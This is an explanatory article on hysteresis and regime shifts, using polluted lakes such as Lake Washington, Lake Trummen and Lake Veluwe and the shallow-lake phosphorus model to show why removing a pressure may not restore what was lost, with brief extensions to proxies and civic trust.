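# Hysteresis and regime shifts: when removing a pressure does not restore what was lost

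## What does it mean that removing a pressure does not undo its effect?

Some damaged systems recover once the cause of the damage ends, but others stay damaged. Two lakes that received city sewage in the mid-twentieth century show the difference.

Lake Washington, beside Seattle, received growing amounts of treated sewage between 1941 and 1963. Phosphorus in the sewage fed algae that darkened the water and washed ashore to rot. Between 1963 and 1968 the region laid more than 100 miles of large sewer lines and sent the treated sewage to Puget Sound instead. According to King County's *Lake Washington Story*, phosphorus dropped quickly from 70 parts per billion to about 16. In 1964 a person could at times see only 30 inches into the water, but by 1968 they could see 10 feet. According to King County's *'A healthy lake sends a powerful message'* (2025), a leading University of Washington researcher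 considered the lake fully recovered from sewage by the early 1970s.

Lake Trummen, in the Swedish city of Växjö, covers one square kilometre and is 1.6 metres deep on average. The city diverted its sewage and industrial waste water in 1958, "without expected effects", according to the International Lake Environment Committee (ILEC). The algae kept blooming because the mud had stored phosphorus during the sewage years and went on releasing it into the water. The lake changed only after dredgers sucked about 60 centimetres of mud off the bottom in 1970 and 1971. ILEC's *Lake Trummen* reports that phosphorus then fell by 90 percent and the mass of drifting algae by 85 to 90 percent.

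Neither lake is unusual. *Hur tillfrisknade sjöarna?* ("How did the lakes recover?") covers 23 Swedish lakes where sewage was either treated better or diverted completely. Phosphorus fell in 15 of them, and the water became significantly clearer in six. Many of the shallow lakes did not improve at all, again because their own sediments released phosphorus.

### Pressures, stocks and feedback

Sewage was the *pressure* on these lakes, the outside cause that pushes a system down. Fishing is a pressure on a fish population, and a target that people are paid to hit can be a pressure on whatever the target leaves out. A *stock* is a quantity that builds up and runs down over time, such as the fish in a sea or the trust in a town. Ending a pressure stops the drain on a stock but does not refill it. The stock refills only if the process that built it works again, and the pressure may have damaged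 that process too.

*Positive feedback* is a process in which a change causes more change in the same direction. In a shallow lake, underwater plants hold the sediment down and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae, which keeps the water clear enough for light to reach the plants. Once the plants have gone, fish eat the unprotected water fleas and stir up the mud as they feed, and the murky water keeps new plants from growing. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) gives an exact rule for identifying such a loop. Each effect in a closed chain is marked plus or minus, and the feedback is positive if the product of the signs is positive. Plants reduce algae and algae reduce plants, so both effects are negative and their product is positive. A pair of competitors can therefore form a positive feedback loop.

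A loop of this kind can give a system *alternative stable states*, two or more conditions that can each persist under the same outside pressure. Two otherwise identical lakes could receive the same amount of phosphorus every year, yet one could be clear and the other green because their histories differ. "Stable" here means that the system returns to its state after a small disturbance, although real populations fluctuate all the time.

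A *regime shift* is a large, lasting change in how a system works, usually held in place by feedback. In *hysteresis*, a system recovers only at a lower pressure than the one at which it collapsed. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) treats hysteresis as sufficient but not necessary for a regime shift, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. A dramatic collapse alone is therefore little indication of how hard it will be to reverse.

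### Slow recovery, hysteresis and irreversible loss

"The damage is permanent" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different response.

In *slow recovery*, the stock returns to its old level by itself once the pressure ends, but takes years or generations. Patience is enough.

A system with *hysteresis* has two thresholds. It falls into the degraded state when pressure rises to the *collapse threshold*, and it leaves that state only when pressure drops to the lower *recovery threshold*. Between the two, the system stays in whichever state it is already in. Reducing the pressure to just below the collapse threshold therefore does not restore a degraded system, however long the pressure stays there.

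*Irreversible loss* means that no reduction of the original pressure, even to zero, brings the old state back. Restoring it takes some other action, such as the dredging at Lake Trummen. According to *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, loss is irreversible in a model lake when the lake has two stable states even with no pollution coming in. Past a critical concentration of phosphorus, the lake then settles in the green state.

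Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, sort real lakes into three groups. Some clear when phosphorus inputs fall. Others clear only if inputs stay extremely low for an extended period, and the rest need additional interventions. To illustrate the difference, suppose a lake was clear while it received 6 units of phosphorus a year and turned green when the input passed 10.

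| | Input cut to 6 | Input cut to 3 | Input cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | clears, in time | clears, in time | clears, in time |
| Hysteresis (recovery threshold at 4) | stays green | clears | clears |
| Irreversible loss | stays green | stays green | stays green |

The equations that describe the lake determine how the two thresholds arise and how far apart they are. Hysteresis and slow recovery can also occur together, since a lake that has dropped below its recovery threshold may still need decades to clear.

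The difference between slow recovery and no recovery matters less in practice when a *slow variable* is involved, a part of the system that changes over years or decades and sets where the thresholds lie. Phosphorus in farm soil is the standard example. It builds up over decades of fertilizing and keeps washing into lakes after the fertilizing stops. Eutrophic lakes, which are over-enriched with nutrients, may take a thousand years to recover (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*). That is slow recovery by the definition above, but for people who use the lake now, the loss is effectively permanent. For this reason, Rocha and colleagues argue that a change without proven hysteresis can still be called a regime shift if reversing it takes longer than a human life.

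Whether removing a pressure undoes its effect can also depend on what counts as part of the system, as it does when someone claims that a town has "recovered". Some climate scientists doubt that Arctic summer sea ice shows hysteresis. If they are right, the ice would return in a cooler climate, but Rocha and colleagues point out that the species and ways of life that depend on it would not return with it.

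### Why the outcomes look alike at first

In the first years after a pressure ends, a system that is recovering slowly can look the same in the data as one that is stuck, because the stock is still low in both. Lake Trummen bloomed for twelve years after the diversion. That record is consistent with either a lake that would have cleared by 1990, as its mud slowly lost its phosphorus, or one that would never have cleared. Nobody can now tell which it was, because the lake was dredged before the difference could show.

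Even a full record of decline and recovery can make a slow response look like hysteresis. When a system has hysteresis, a graph of its state against the pressure on it follows one path as the pressure rises and another as it falls, but a system that simply responds slowly also produces two paths. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, warn that some hysteresis-like pattern will always appear unless the system responds much faster than the pressure changes. For example, trust that takes a generation to rebuild would look like hysteresis to anyone who checked after five years. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, concluded that only long-term experiments on whole ecosystems and case histories of recovery give reliable evidence for policy.

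Before a long record is available, the simplest sign of whether a stock is recovering slowly or being held down by feedback is whether it is rising. If there is only one stable state and the pressure has gone, a depleted stock should rise, however slowly. A stock held down by feedback stays near its low level and falls back after a good year. But recovery can be under way before the stock shows it. Mud in a lake can lose phosphorus for years before the water looks any better, so researchers need to measure the slow variable, in this case the phosphorus in the mud, as well as the stock. An early rise may also not last. At Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands, managers thinned out the fish, which cleared the water and brought the plants back, but six years later the lake began to return to its turbid state.

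A system may have two stable states if it recovers from small losses but not from large ones. With only one stable state, a stock recovers from a loss of any size, though larger losses take longer. With two, a loss beyond some threshold moves the stock towards the other state. Beisner (2003) describes this pattern in ecological communities, which return to the same configuration after a small disturbance but may move to a different one after a large disturbance. The practical test is to compare places that the same pressure hit lightly and hard. If the hard-hit places are behind but improving, recovery is slow. If they show no improvement long after the others have recovered, a second stable state becomes a serious possibility. Scheffer and Carpenter cite a natural version of this comparison, in which gravel pit lakes in one area of Britain settled into either a clear or a turbid state, depending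 on how the pits had been dug, and stayed that way for decades. All such comparisons are limited because the places may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

It also matters whether a known feedback holds the low state in place. Ruling out a feedback is more informative than finding one. Paige and colleagues point to a theorem, proved in 2003, about the standard kind of model that tracks quantities through time with differential equations. Apart from degenerate borderline cases, such a model can have two or more equilibria only if it contains a positive feedback loop, so without a loop there is no second state to be stuck in. Finding a loop doesn't establish that a second state exists, because the loop also has to be strong enough. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues note in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) that shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis in response to nutrients,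 while deeper lakes may respond smoothly. That fits the opening pair, since Lake Washington lies in a deep glacial trough and much of Lake Trummen is shallow enough for an adult to stand in.

None of these signs is proof. Scheffer and Carpenter hold that field data can hint at alternative stable states but can never be conclusive, and that experiments are easier to interpret. Rocha and colleagues add that demonstrating such states would require tipping a system into another state and back, which is often impossible or unethical. This is sometimes feasible with a lake but not with a town, so evidence about societies will mostly be suggestive.

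### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The pressure that matters most for societies here comes from measurement. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something valued, such as test scores for education or step counts for health. Neth, who gives these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, grants that proxies have advantages, since the true value is often too complicated to measure. *Proxy optimization* means trying hard to raise a proxy, and it can damage the valued thing that the proxy leaves out. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

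John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) retell a case from colonial Hanoi in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. In 1902, French officials who feared bubonic plague paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Thousands of tails arrived, but people soon saw live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. Cancelling the scheme did not undo its effects, because the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

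Optimizing a proxy does not always end badly. In University of Bonn (2023), one of the researchers behind the Hanoi example stresses that pressure on a measure does not necessarily make it useless. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pushing the proxy up remains useful where extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further pushing first stops helping and then does harm.

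Neth uses a small model to show where the harm comes from. Happiness and beauty both matter, but limited resources force a trade-off between them, and only happiness is easy to measure. If a world starts with 3 units of each, maximizing happiness alone leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 units of each, the same policy also eliminates beauty but raises the total slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

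In the model, however, beauty remains as easy to produce as it was before, so nothing prevents a return to 3 and 3 as soon as someone notices the mistake. Real goods are often stocks, which take time to rebuild and may need some of what was lost in order to grow.

### The question for societies

When a society stops using a measure that led it astray, the trust or civic capacity it lost in the meantime may or may not return. *Civic capacity* is a community's ability to organize and solve shared problems through associations, local news, volunteering and working institutions. Suppose a local newspaper chases clicks for ten years and stops covering the town council. Its reporters leave, and residents get out of the habit of attending meetings. Then a new owner abandons the click target, which removes the pressure. Whether coverage and attendance recover depends on which kind of system the town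 is.

If civic capacity comes back by itself, late correction is good enough, and the harm from delay is limited to the bad years and the wait for recovery. If it does not, the timing of correction decides the outcome, because a measure that does little lasting harm if dropped just before the collapse threshold may leave the town stuck with low civic capacity if dropped just after. Arguments about AI and slow drift also depend on whether what was lost comes back by itself.

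There are decent reasons to expect recovery. The residents are still there, and the town has no equivalent of the mud in a lake. People, unlike fish and algae, can also notice a loss and set out to repair it. The town may not have a second stable state at all, since even lakes, which helped make the idea famous, don't always show one. Rocha and colleagues cite recent work on large sets of lakes in which many did not behave as the theory of alternative stable states predicts.

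Feedback could keep trust low even after the original cause of its decline has gone. People tend to trust when they expect others to be trustworthy, and in a town where few people trust each other, they have few chances to learn that others can be trusted. Similarly, an association with no members has trouble attracting its first. Rocha and colleagues list the collapse of cooperation among their examples of regime shifts, and describe poverty traps as feedbacks through income, education or disease that keep people poor despite development efforts. They also report that simple models of social contagion, in which behaviour spreads from person to person, change smoothly, while versions that include groups or networks produce hysteresis. Because people live in groups and networks, a second stable state is plausible for trust, but the feedback would still have to be strong enough to sustain it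 without the original cause.

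## How does hysteresis arise, and how far must the pressure fall?

Simple models can put numbers on how strong a feedback must be to hold a system in its degraded state. It helps to start with a stock that has no such feedback and merely recovers slowly:

dS/dt = (S* − S)/T

The left side is how fast the stock S changes. On the right, S* is the full level to which the stock returns, and T is a time that sets how quickly it recovers. The further the stock lies below its full level, the faster it grows. Suppose a town's stock of trust has a full level of 100, has fallen to 60, and has a T of 20 years. Once the pressure ends, trust grows by about 2 points in the first year and by less each year after. Half the gap closes in about 14 years (20 times the natural logarithm of 2) and nine tenths in about 46 (20 times the natural logarithm of 10).

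A steady pressure that removes p points a year adds a term −p to the equation, and the stock settles T × p below its full level. A pressure of 2 points a year holds trust at 60, and a pressure of 1 point would hold it at 80. Halving the pressure restores half the loss, however long the pressure has lasted.

Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997) write in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* that a system that returns to equilibrium from any distance "cannot fail us or surprise us". They object that much theory, including most economic theory, starts from equations for such systems and so excludes collapse by assumption. The assumption is that damage to the stock never damages the process that rebuilds it, but in a polluted lake it can.

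### The lake model, term by term

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, described such a lake with a single equation that researchers have used ever since. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it as

dP/dt = L − sP + rP²/(P² + m²)

P is the amount of phosphorus in the algae and water. People want less of it, unlike trust, so recovery here means that P falls.

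The first term, L, is the pressure, which is the input of phosphorus from farms and sewage. The second term, sP, is the loss, which is the fixed share of the phosphorus that sinks to the bottom, flows out of the lake or ends up in other living things each year. With these two terms alone, the lake would behave like the town above, settling at P = L/s and returning there after any disturbance.

The third term is recycling, the phosphorus that comes back out of the mud. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Gromov and Upmann, 2021) explains its S shape. The mud releases little phosphorus while P is low, then much more once P passes a critical level, until the release levels off at a maximum rate r. At P = m, recycling is half that maximum. Recycling is the positive feedback, because more phosphorus in the water makes the mud release more.

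Five symbols are more than the problem needs. Mäler and colleagues measure phosphorus in multiples of m (x = P/m) and input as a fraction of maximum recycling (a = L/r). They combine the other constants into b = sm/r, which compares how fast the lake loses phosphorus with how fast the mud can return it. With time rescaled to match, the equation becomes

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

A manager who cuts pollution lowers a. The lake itself determines b.

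### Three kinds of lake

The lake is in balance when dx/dt is zero, which means that a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). This formula gives the input a that would hold the lake's phosphorus at level x. If the required input rises steadily with x, every input corresponds to exactly one phosphorus level, and the lake retraces its path when the input falls. But if it rises, dips and then rises again as x increases, some inputs correspond to three levels.

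A dip appears only if recycling at some point grows faster with x than loss does. Loss grows at the constant rate b. Recycling grows at the rate 2x/(1 + x²)², which peaks at 3√3/8, or about 0.65, when x = 1/√3. If b is above this peak, there is no dip and the lake is reversible.

If b is lower, the curve has a peak and a trough. The peak is the collapse threshold. As the input rises past it, the low-phosphorus balance disappears and x climbs to the high one. The trough is the recovery threshold, since the high balance disappears only when the input drops below it. For inputs between the two thresholds, both balances are stable, with an unstable one between them. At the unstable balance, a little extra phosphorus increases recycling more than it increases loss, so x keeps rising, while a little less sends x down.

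The lake can recover through input cuts alone only if the trough lies above zero. At zero input, a balance with phosphorus still in the water requires b = x/(1 + x²), and the right side reaches its maximum of 1/2 at x = 1. So when b is 0.5 or below, recycling can replace everything the lake loses even with no pollution coming in. Below 0.5, the recovery threshold is negative, which no input can be. Mäler and colleagues point out that only a change in b can then restore the lake, for example by releasing certain fish to alter its animal life. Removing mud would also raise b, since it lowers r. Lakes with b between 0.5 and 0.65 are hysteretic.

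Even a reversible change can be large when the input rises only slightly. In a lake with b = 0.66, raising the input by 9 percent, from 0.126 to 0.138, doubles the phosphorus from 0.4 to 0.8. This would look like a collapse to people on the shore, but lowering the input back to 0.126 would return the phosphorus to 0.4.

### How far the input must fall

Two hypothetical lakes each have mud that can release at most 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year. The first, with b = 0.52, stays clear until the input reaches about 74 kilograms a year (a = 0.074). Its phosphorus then rises more than fourfold, from x = 0.31 to x = 1.44, and the lake turns green. Cutting the input to 70 kilograms, or even to 40, lowers the phosphorus somewhat, but the lake stays green. It recovers only if the input falls below about 20 kilograms (a = 0.020), nearly three quarters below the collapse threshold.

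In the second lake, b is 0.60. The lake collapses at about 102 kilograms and recovers at about 90, so a cut of about an eighth is enough.

The recycling term is identical in the two lakes. If they also share the same m, the only difference is that the first loses phosphorus 13 percent more slowly. Solving the equation for other values of b shows how quickly the gap grows:

| b | Collapse threshold (a) | Recovery threshold (a) | Cut needed |
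|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | none | none | none beyond undoing the rise |
| 0.64 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.51 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 86% |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | none | no cut is enough |

As b falls, the collapse threshold moves much less than the recovery threshold. The input at which a lake collapsed is therefore a poor guide to the input at which it will recover.

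Finding a feedback also doesn't show how large the gap is, or whether there is one. Paige and colleagues give an example with two competing species, each with a small inflow of migrants. If each species suppresses its rival twice as strongly as it suppresses itself, there are two stable states, one dominated by each species. If it suppresses its rival only half as strongly, the two always settle into the same mixture. The diagram of who harms whom is the same in both cases. So showing that distrust breeds distrust in a town does not establish how far a damaging target must be relaxed, or whether relaxing it a little would be enough.

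Hysteresis depends on the shape of the feedback as well as its strength. In the general version of the lake model, an exponent q replaces the 2 in the recycling term, and a larger q makes the switch from low to high recycling steeper. Scheffer and colleagues note that steeper switches create stronger hysteresis. With b = 0.70, the lake is reversible at q = 2, but at q = 4 it is hysteretic and needs a cut of about 46 percent. Although the size of the required cut depends on q, Gromov and Upmann report that larger values leave the qualitative picture much the same, and that researchers usually set q to 2 because this makes the algebra easier.

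More detailed models also produce wide gaps between collapse and recovery. The full-scale shallow-lake model in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* has two stable states at inputs between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. Inputs must therefore fall about 65 percent from the collapse point before the modelled lake recovers. Records from real lakes are needed to check whether actual gaps are similar. Mäler and colleagues say that estimates of the constants vary considerably from lake to lake. Lowering b from 0.60 to 0.52 turns a modest cut into a drastic one, so the recovery threshold is very uncertain when b is uncertain.

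### How long the cut must last

Just below the recovery threshold, the high-phosphorus balance no longer exists, but near its former level loss only slightly exceeds recycling plus input, so phosphorus falls very slowly there. If the input to the lake with b = 0.52 drops to 0.019, barely below the threshold, just after the collapse, phosphorus takes about 245 time units to return to x = 0.3, roughly its level before the collapse. One unit is the time the mud would need to supply the amount m at its maximum release rate. The return takes about 52 units with an input of 0.010 and about 33 with no input.

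A manager who cut the input to 0.019 might well conclude, after 100 time units, that the loss was irreversible. A deeper cut would show sooner whether it was.

The cut does not have to be permanent, because once the lake is clear the input can rise again to any level below the collapse threshold. Mäler and colleagues work through a case with b = 0.60 in which communities around the lake value both clean water and the farming that pollutes it. With the weights the paper gives to each, the best steady input is 0.1. But two communities acting in their own interests can end up with a total input of 0.2108 and a green lake. If they then agree to cooperate, cutting the input to 0.1 will not clear the water. They have to cut it to about 0.09, wait for the lake to clear, and then raise it to 0.1.

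That best input is only 2 percent below the collapse threshold of 0.1021, and it is best only for someone who knows the equation exactly and faces no bad weather. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock therefore calculated the most profitable policy under random inputs, delays in carrying out decisions and uncertain constants. Allowing for these usually lowered the best input, and they concluded that targets should be stricter than a model without uncertainty suggests.

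### Slow variables move the thresholds

The mud's capacity to release phosphorus, treated so far as a constant, depends on how much phosphorus the mud holds, which changes over decades. Gromov and Upmann describe an extended model with three stocks of phosphorus: in the soil around the lake, in the water, and in the sediment. Recycling is proportional to the sediment stock, which gains the phosphorus that sinks out of the water and loses what returns to the water or is buried too deep to return.

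Suppose the second lake above, with b = 0.60 and a maximum release of 1,000 kilograms, has received a steady 95 kilograms a year for decades, below its collapse threshold of 102. Over that time its mud has grown richer, which has raised the maximum release by about 15 percent and lowered b to 0.52. The collapse threshold has fallen to about 85 kilograms, and the recovery threshold from 90 to about 23. The lake turns green because the unchanged input now exceeds the collapse threshold. It will not clear again until the input falls below about 23 kilograms a year, even though 95 used to be safe.

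Ludwig and colleagues compare this to a raft with a weight on top and people walking about on it. The weight represents the slow variable. As it grows, it takes less and less movement to tip the raft, until the raft tips over while everyone is in their usual places, and an observer who watched only the passengers would find no cause.

The sediment can also help the lake recover. If the input falls to 60 kilograms a year while the recovery threshold is 23, the lake stays green. But if the mud gradually loses phosphorus, the threshold rises, and once it passes 60 the water clears without any further cut in input. In that case, what looked like hysteresis after thirty years turns out after sixty to be slow recovery. The mud may not lose enough phosphorus for this to happen, because green water keeps resupplying it. Gromov and Upmann note that even after the sediment has fully adjusted, the extended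 model can still have either one balance or three.

Farm soil keeps losing phosphorus to the lake after the fertilizing stops, so how far the pressure must fall depends on whether "pressure" means current fertilizer use or the phosphorus still reaching the lake from past use. The University of Wisconsin–Madison quotes Carpenter as saying that eutrophication of this type is not reversible without substantial changes in how people manage soil.

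In some systems the slow variable responds to the fast one, producing a cycle. Ludwig and colleagues describe such a cycle in the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on North American conifers. As a forest grows, it passes a threshold at which budworm numbers jump. The outbreak kills trees, but the insects stay numerous until the foliage has thinned to well below the level at which the outbreak began. Then their numbers crash and the forest regrows.

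### Brief shocks and sustained pressures

Ecologists often picture a system as a ball on a landscape of hills and valleys, where each valley is a stable state. Beisner and colleagues use this picture to distinguish two ways the ball can move between valleys. A brief shock pushes it over a hill without changing the landscape. A sustained pressure reshapes the landscape, and if the ball's valley flattens out completely, the ball rolls away without a push. In the lake model, a storm that washes in soil changes x, and a permanent rise in sewage raises a.

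The lake with b = 0.60 and an input of 0.1 has a clear state at x = 1/3, a green state at x = 1 and an unstable balance at x = 1/2. If a storm raises x from 0.33 to 0.48, the lake returns to its clear state by itself, but if a slightly larger storm raises x to 0.53, the lake turns green. It then stays green after the storm water has gone, even though its regular input never reached the collapse threshold.

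A sustained pressure below the collapse threshold can still do harm, because it reduces the size of the shock that the lake can absorb. In the same lake, with x starting at its clear level, the smallest shock that tips it depends on the input:

| Input (a) | Clear level (x) | Smallest shock that tips the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.100 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.102 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

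When the input rises from 0.100 to 0.102, the water gets only slightly worse, but the margin of safety falls by four fifths. In Carpenter, Brock and Hanson's simulations of lake management, phosphorus slowly built up in the sediment and brought the lake closer to its threshold, and then one year of unusually large input triggered an algal bloom. Changing how the simulated managers were elected or made decisions affected how often this happened but never prevented it.

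*Resilience* can mean the size of the shock a system can absorb or the speed at which it returns after a small one. Beisner and colleagues relate the first to the width of the valley and the second to the steepness of its sides. The two can differ sharply. The town with a T of 20 years returns slowly, but from any depth. A lake may return quickly after most storms but not at all after a somewhat larger one, so a record of quick recoveries is weak evidence that it will recover from the next storm.

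The two pictures of change have separate origins. The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed in 1969 that communities of species could have alternative stable states. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, used the term "domain of attraction" for the region from which a system returns to a given state. He argued that managers should care less about keeping a population constant than about its persistence, and suspected that taking a steady maximum catch might make extinction more likely. May (1977), in *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states*, described grazing, harvesting, insect pests and parasites in one mathematical framework, and Beisner and colleagues trace the interest in changing conditions to that work. Marten Scheffer then modelled how plants and algae compete for dominance in shallow lakes, which became the theory's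 classic case. Besides shocks and sustained pressures, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, list a third way for a system to tip, in which conditions change too fast for it to follow, even though a slower change of the same size would have been harmless.

Whether something counts as a shock or a pressure depends partly on the timescale. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) links the two by describing a disturbance in terms of the size of each kick and the recovery time before the next. Suppose storms keep hitting the lake with b = 0.60 and an input of 0.1, and each raises x by 0.1. If they come every 100 units of the model's time, the lake nearly returns to its clear level before each new storm and stays clear indefinitely. If they come every 30 units, it recovers only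 partly each time, and the third storm takes x to about 0.53, beyond the point from which the lake can recover, although no single storm was large enough to do this alone. Storms every 30 units raise the average input by 0.0033 to 0.1033, above the collapse threshold of 0.1021, while storms every 100 units raise it only to 0.101.

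## What happened when nutrients were cut from polluted lakes?

Most polluted lakes with long records improved after people cut the nutrients flowing into them, though many took 10 to 15 years. Some stayed murky for longer. In one of these, phosphorus released from the mud, which is the only feedback in the lake model, contributed little to the murkiness.

In shallow lakes, underwater plants and clear water also sustain each other. The plants take up nutrients too, as Scheffer notes in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001). Once algae have shaded out the plants, waves and fish stir up the bare mud. The suspended mud blocks light even when the water contains little phosphorus, so a lake can stay murky after its algae have thinned out.

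### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, covers about 30 square kilometres and is 1.5 metres deep on average. It formed in 1957, when engineers reclaimed land from a much larger lake. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues reconstructed its history from more than 30 years of monitoring in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007). At first the water was clear to the bottom everywhere, even in summer, and stoneworts (large algae that grow like underwater plants) covered much of the lake bed. Then sewage works and farmland streams loaded the lake with phosphorus. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone, and *Planktothrix*, a thread-like cyanobacterium, bloomed all year round. *Planktothrix* grows well in dim light and casts more shade than a mixed community of algae, so its blooms kept the water dim enough for it to outcompete other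 species.

In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus input from more than 3 grams per square metre of lake a year to about 1. They also began flushing the lake each winter with cleaner water from a neighbouring polder. Phosphorus and algae soon fell to about a quarter of their peak levels, but the water stayed murky. In the late 1970s algae had caused about half of the murkiness. After the cut, mud and other suspended matter contributed more than four times as much as algae. Loose material had built up on the bottom during the polluted years, and wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring it up.

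The lake recovered in stages. *Planktothrix* lost its dominance in the mid-1980s, after a run of severe winters. Stoneworts returned to the shallowest areas around 1990, and for several years the water above them was clear while the deeper parts remained murky. From 1993 to 1998, commercial fishing reduced bream from about 120 kilograms per hectare to 40. The stoneworts then spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter the water as they feed, came back in large numbers. From 1996 the whole lake was clear. Dredging and record rainfall clouded it in 2002, but it cleared again the next year.

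The stoneworts had disappeared when phosphorus in the water exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre, and they returned only after it fell below 0.10. Ibelings and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the stirred-up sediment and little to phosphorus from the mud. A treatment that only locked phosphorus into the mud would therefore have left most of the gap.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Nobody measured the stoneworts before 1969, so the researchers estimated their earlier extent from counts of the swans, coots and other birds that ate them. By that estimate, the plants shrank from about 60 percent of the lake in the early 1960s to 10 percent by 1967, when phosphorus was only about 0.17 milligrams per litre. The decline therefore began below 0.20, and the true collapse threshold may be lower. Some of the gap may also reflect delayed recovery, because stoneworts need years to build up a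 store of seed-like spores in the sediment. Nitrogen also fell during the same period, which may have helped the plants.

The side-by-side clear and murky water is harder to explain as a delayed recovery. Both areas were in the same lake and shared its phosphorus supply, and the clear areas soon cleared again after storms. But the clear areas were also the shallowest, where light reaches the bottom most easily. Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone cannot prove cause and effect, and that they cannot be sure how the lake would have recovered if the bream had stayed. Hysteresis is the most likely explanation of the record, but a slow recovery sped up by the fishing would look much the same.

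If this is hysteresis, it now helps keep the lake clear. Ibelings and colleagues expect the lake to stay clear at phosphorus levels of 0.10 to 0.15, provided that managers look after the stoneworts, mussels and fish. In the early 1980s the lake was murky at such levels.

### Thirty-five recoveries

*Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2005), the largest of the early comparisons of recovery, covers 35 lakes, including Lake Veluwe. Scientists who knew each lake filled in a questionnaire and supplied measurements from the time of peak pollution and every five years after it. The records run for 5 to 35 years after nutrient inputs were cut. Summer phosphorus fell in all 13 deep lakes and in 76 percent of the 22 shallow ones. In most of the lakes, algae declined and the water became clearer.

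The delay was longer than flushing alone would cause. In a well-mixed lake whose sediment releases no phosphorus, replacing the water three times removes about 95 percent of the excess. That would take about seven years in Lake Washington, where water stays for 2.4 years on average, and about two months in the fastest-flushing lakes of the set. But in most of the lakes, phosphorus took 10 to 15 years to settle at a new level, and how quickly the water was replaced made little difference. Jeppesen and colleagues attributed the delay to phosphorus released from the sediment.

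They could also check whether the lakes were stuck. A standard formula predicts the phosphorus in a lake from the phosphorus in the water flowing into it:

lake concentration = inflow concentration / (1 + √t)

Here t is the average time in years that water stays in the lake. If water stays for one year, the lake should have half the phosphorus concentration of its inflow. In the 29 lakes with data on inputs, concentrations were typically higher than the formula predicts for the first 5 to 10 years after the cut, but came close to the prediction after 10 to 15 years. A lake whose mud could keep it polluted indefinitely would have stayed above the prediction, so this pattern suggests slow recovery.

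Summer phosphorus rose in some of the lakes, from 0.098 to 0.136 milligrams per litre in Lake Balaton in Hungary and from 0.069 to 0.101 in Lake Okeechobee in Florida. Danish lakes make up over a third of the shallow group, and without them the share with falling summer phosphorus drops from 76 to 62 percent. A lake that reaches a new phosphorus level has not necessarily returned to its former state. Few of the lakes had records of underwater plants, and in some of those that did, the plants did not spread even though the water had cleared.

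### Quick recoveries

Lake Washington and Lake Constance are among the clearest successes. Lake Washington cleared within a few years once sewage stopped flowing into it. Lake Constance had been one of the most nutrient-poor lakes in Europe before industry and towns grew around it in the mid-twentieth century. Over the 25 years that Jeppesen and colleagues covered, its summer phosphorus fell from 0.087 to 0.013 milligrams per litre. Schindler reports that strict controls began in the early 1980s and that by 2007 phosphorus was almost back to its natural level. Algae had fallen in proportion, even though a warming climate tends to make the lake more productive.

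Schindler also writes that Lake Washington showed "strong hysteresis", but he uses the word for any delay in recovery. Algae there declined over several years, in step with phosphorus. Nothing in that description suggests a separate recovery threshold, so by the definitions used here Lake Washington is a case of slow recovery rather than hysteresis, though it was relatively quick for such a case.

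Experiments in Canada produced even faster recoveries. In 1971 and 1972 researchers fertilized Lake 304, in the Experimental Lakes Area, with phosphorus, nitrogen and sugar, and algae bloomed. For the next two years they kept adding nitrogen and carbon but left out the phosphorus, and the algae quickly returned to nearly their original abundance and mix of species. Two more years of added phosphorus brought the bloom back, and the lake recovered again when the researchers stopped adding it. According to Schindler, algae in all the fertilized lakes there declined rapidly once phosphorus levels fell.

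Researchers can rarely push a system into a degraded state and back twice. But two years of fertilizer leaves much less phosphorus in the mud than decades of sewage, so the experiment is weak evidence about lakes with a long history of pollution. Lakes Washington and Constance had such a history, but they average 33 and 101 metres deep. At those depths, waves can't reach most of the mud and rooted plants never grew across most of the bottom, so the feedbacks that kept Lake Veluwe murky have little effect there.

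### Lakes that did not respond

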